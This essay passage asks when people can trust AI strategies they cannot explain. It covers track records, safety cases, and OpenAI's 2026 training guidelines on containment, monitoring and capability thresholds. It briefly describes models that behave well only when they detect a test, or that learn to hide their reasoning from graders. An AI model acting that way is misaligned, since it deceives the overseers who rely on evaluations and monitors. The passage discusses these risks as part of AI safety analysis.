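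Half a year later, Michie (1989) lectured in Edmonton on the last day of the world computer chess championship. His topics included "machine strategies not necessarily explainable" and "limits to graspability of solutions". He went on from chess to predicting the shapes of proteins. A revised version of the lecture appeared as Michie (1990), *Brute Force in Chess and Science*.

If both positions are right, important systems need rules that people can interpret, but some good strategies have no such rules. People must then either keep those strategies out of important systems or find another reason to trust them.

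DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a large neural network to predict the shapes of proteins, and nobody has a short theory that gives the same answers. Scientists trust its predictions largely because the organisers of a 2020 contest checked them against shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

People who think Michie asked for too much can point to many cases where people rely on something they cannot fully explain. Doctors used general anaesthetics for well over a century without knowing how they worked, and researchers still argue about the details. An experienced nurse may sense that a newborn baby is ill before she can say why. It therefore seems unfair to demand explanations only for machine strategies.

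People usually reply that these things have earned trust through a track record in stable conditions. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust when conditions are regular enough to learn from and the expert has practised for a long time with good feedback. By this standard, people can often trust the nurse, but not someone who picks shares by instinct. Medicines can also fail when conditions change. Thalidomide seemed a very safe sedative in the 1950s, but its makers hadn't tested it properly in pregnancy, and it harmed thousands of unborn children.

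The pump schedule could meet this standard fairly well because the pipes change slowly, the engineers see results every day, and after a few years they will have seen several winters. The plans of a leading language model meet it badly. Developers replace these models within months, so a record may belong to a version that nobody uses any more. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to tell that it is in a trial. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating or training them. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, its clean record is poor evidence of what it will do afterwards.

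### What a safety case asks for

Some industries require a *safety case* when a track record isn't enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

In its 2024 work on the subject, Anthropic used a definition from the British government's AI Safety Institute, under which the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". People have to understand the argument, but not necessarily the strategy. The water company could admit that nobody knows why its schedule saves electricity, then argue that a shield maintains the pressure, that staff measure the chlorine every day, that the trial covers one district, and that an engineer can restore the old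 schedule in minutes. An outsider can check each claim. Anthropic expected a full case for an advanced AI system to run to hundreds of pages and ideally to put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case can also go wrong. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* warns that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe may reason toward that conclusion. It also quotes the researcher Joshua Clymer on faults that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 actions, a test of 10,000 actions has a 90 percent chance of missing it. At 10 million actions a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

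The evidence in a case can also go out of date. AISI, the British institute, wrote in early 2025 that developers could still rule out some severe risks by showing that their models lacked the necessary abilities. This argument no longer works once a model has those abilities.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for training its models more safely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover three areas:

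- *Training.* Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders shouldn't see a model's chain of thought, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its reasoning.
- *Containment.* Developers should attack their own isolation systems to find gaps, and keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter.
- *Monitoring.* A live system should alert a person on call and automatically pause a training run before it does harm.

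They apply only to training with rewards, not to later use of a model inside or outside the company. Zvi wasn't sure they would be enough, but thought they would be far better than current practice if fully carried out.

By 18 November, OpenAI said that it had introduced a safety case process and that it required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

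Four days later Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common standards for testing models and for trying to break safety cases before relying on them. He also proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he did not specify exactly what they must achieve first, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

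On 30 November OpenAI came closer to Michie's position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond people's control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". The company wants limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each threshold. On the same day, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing. Anthropic had delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks.

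OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and would make monitorability the main criterion for passing the first threshold. A reviewer can't tell from either measure whether people can follow a particular plan. For example, a model could write openly that it had compared a million pump schedules and chosen the one with the best score. A monitor would find nothing wrong, but the engineers still wouldn't know why the schedule worked.
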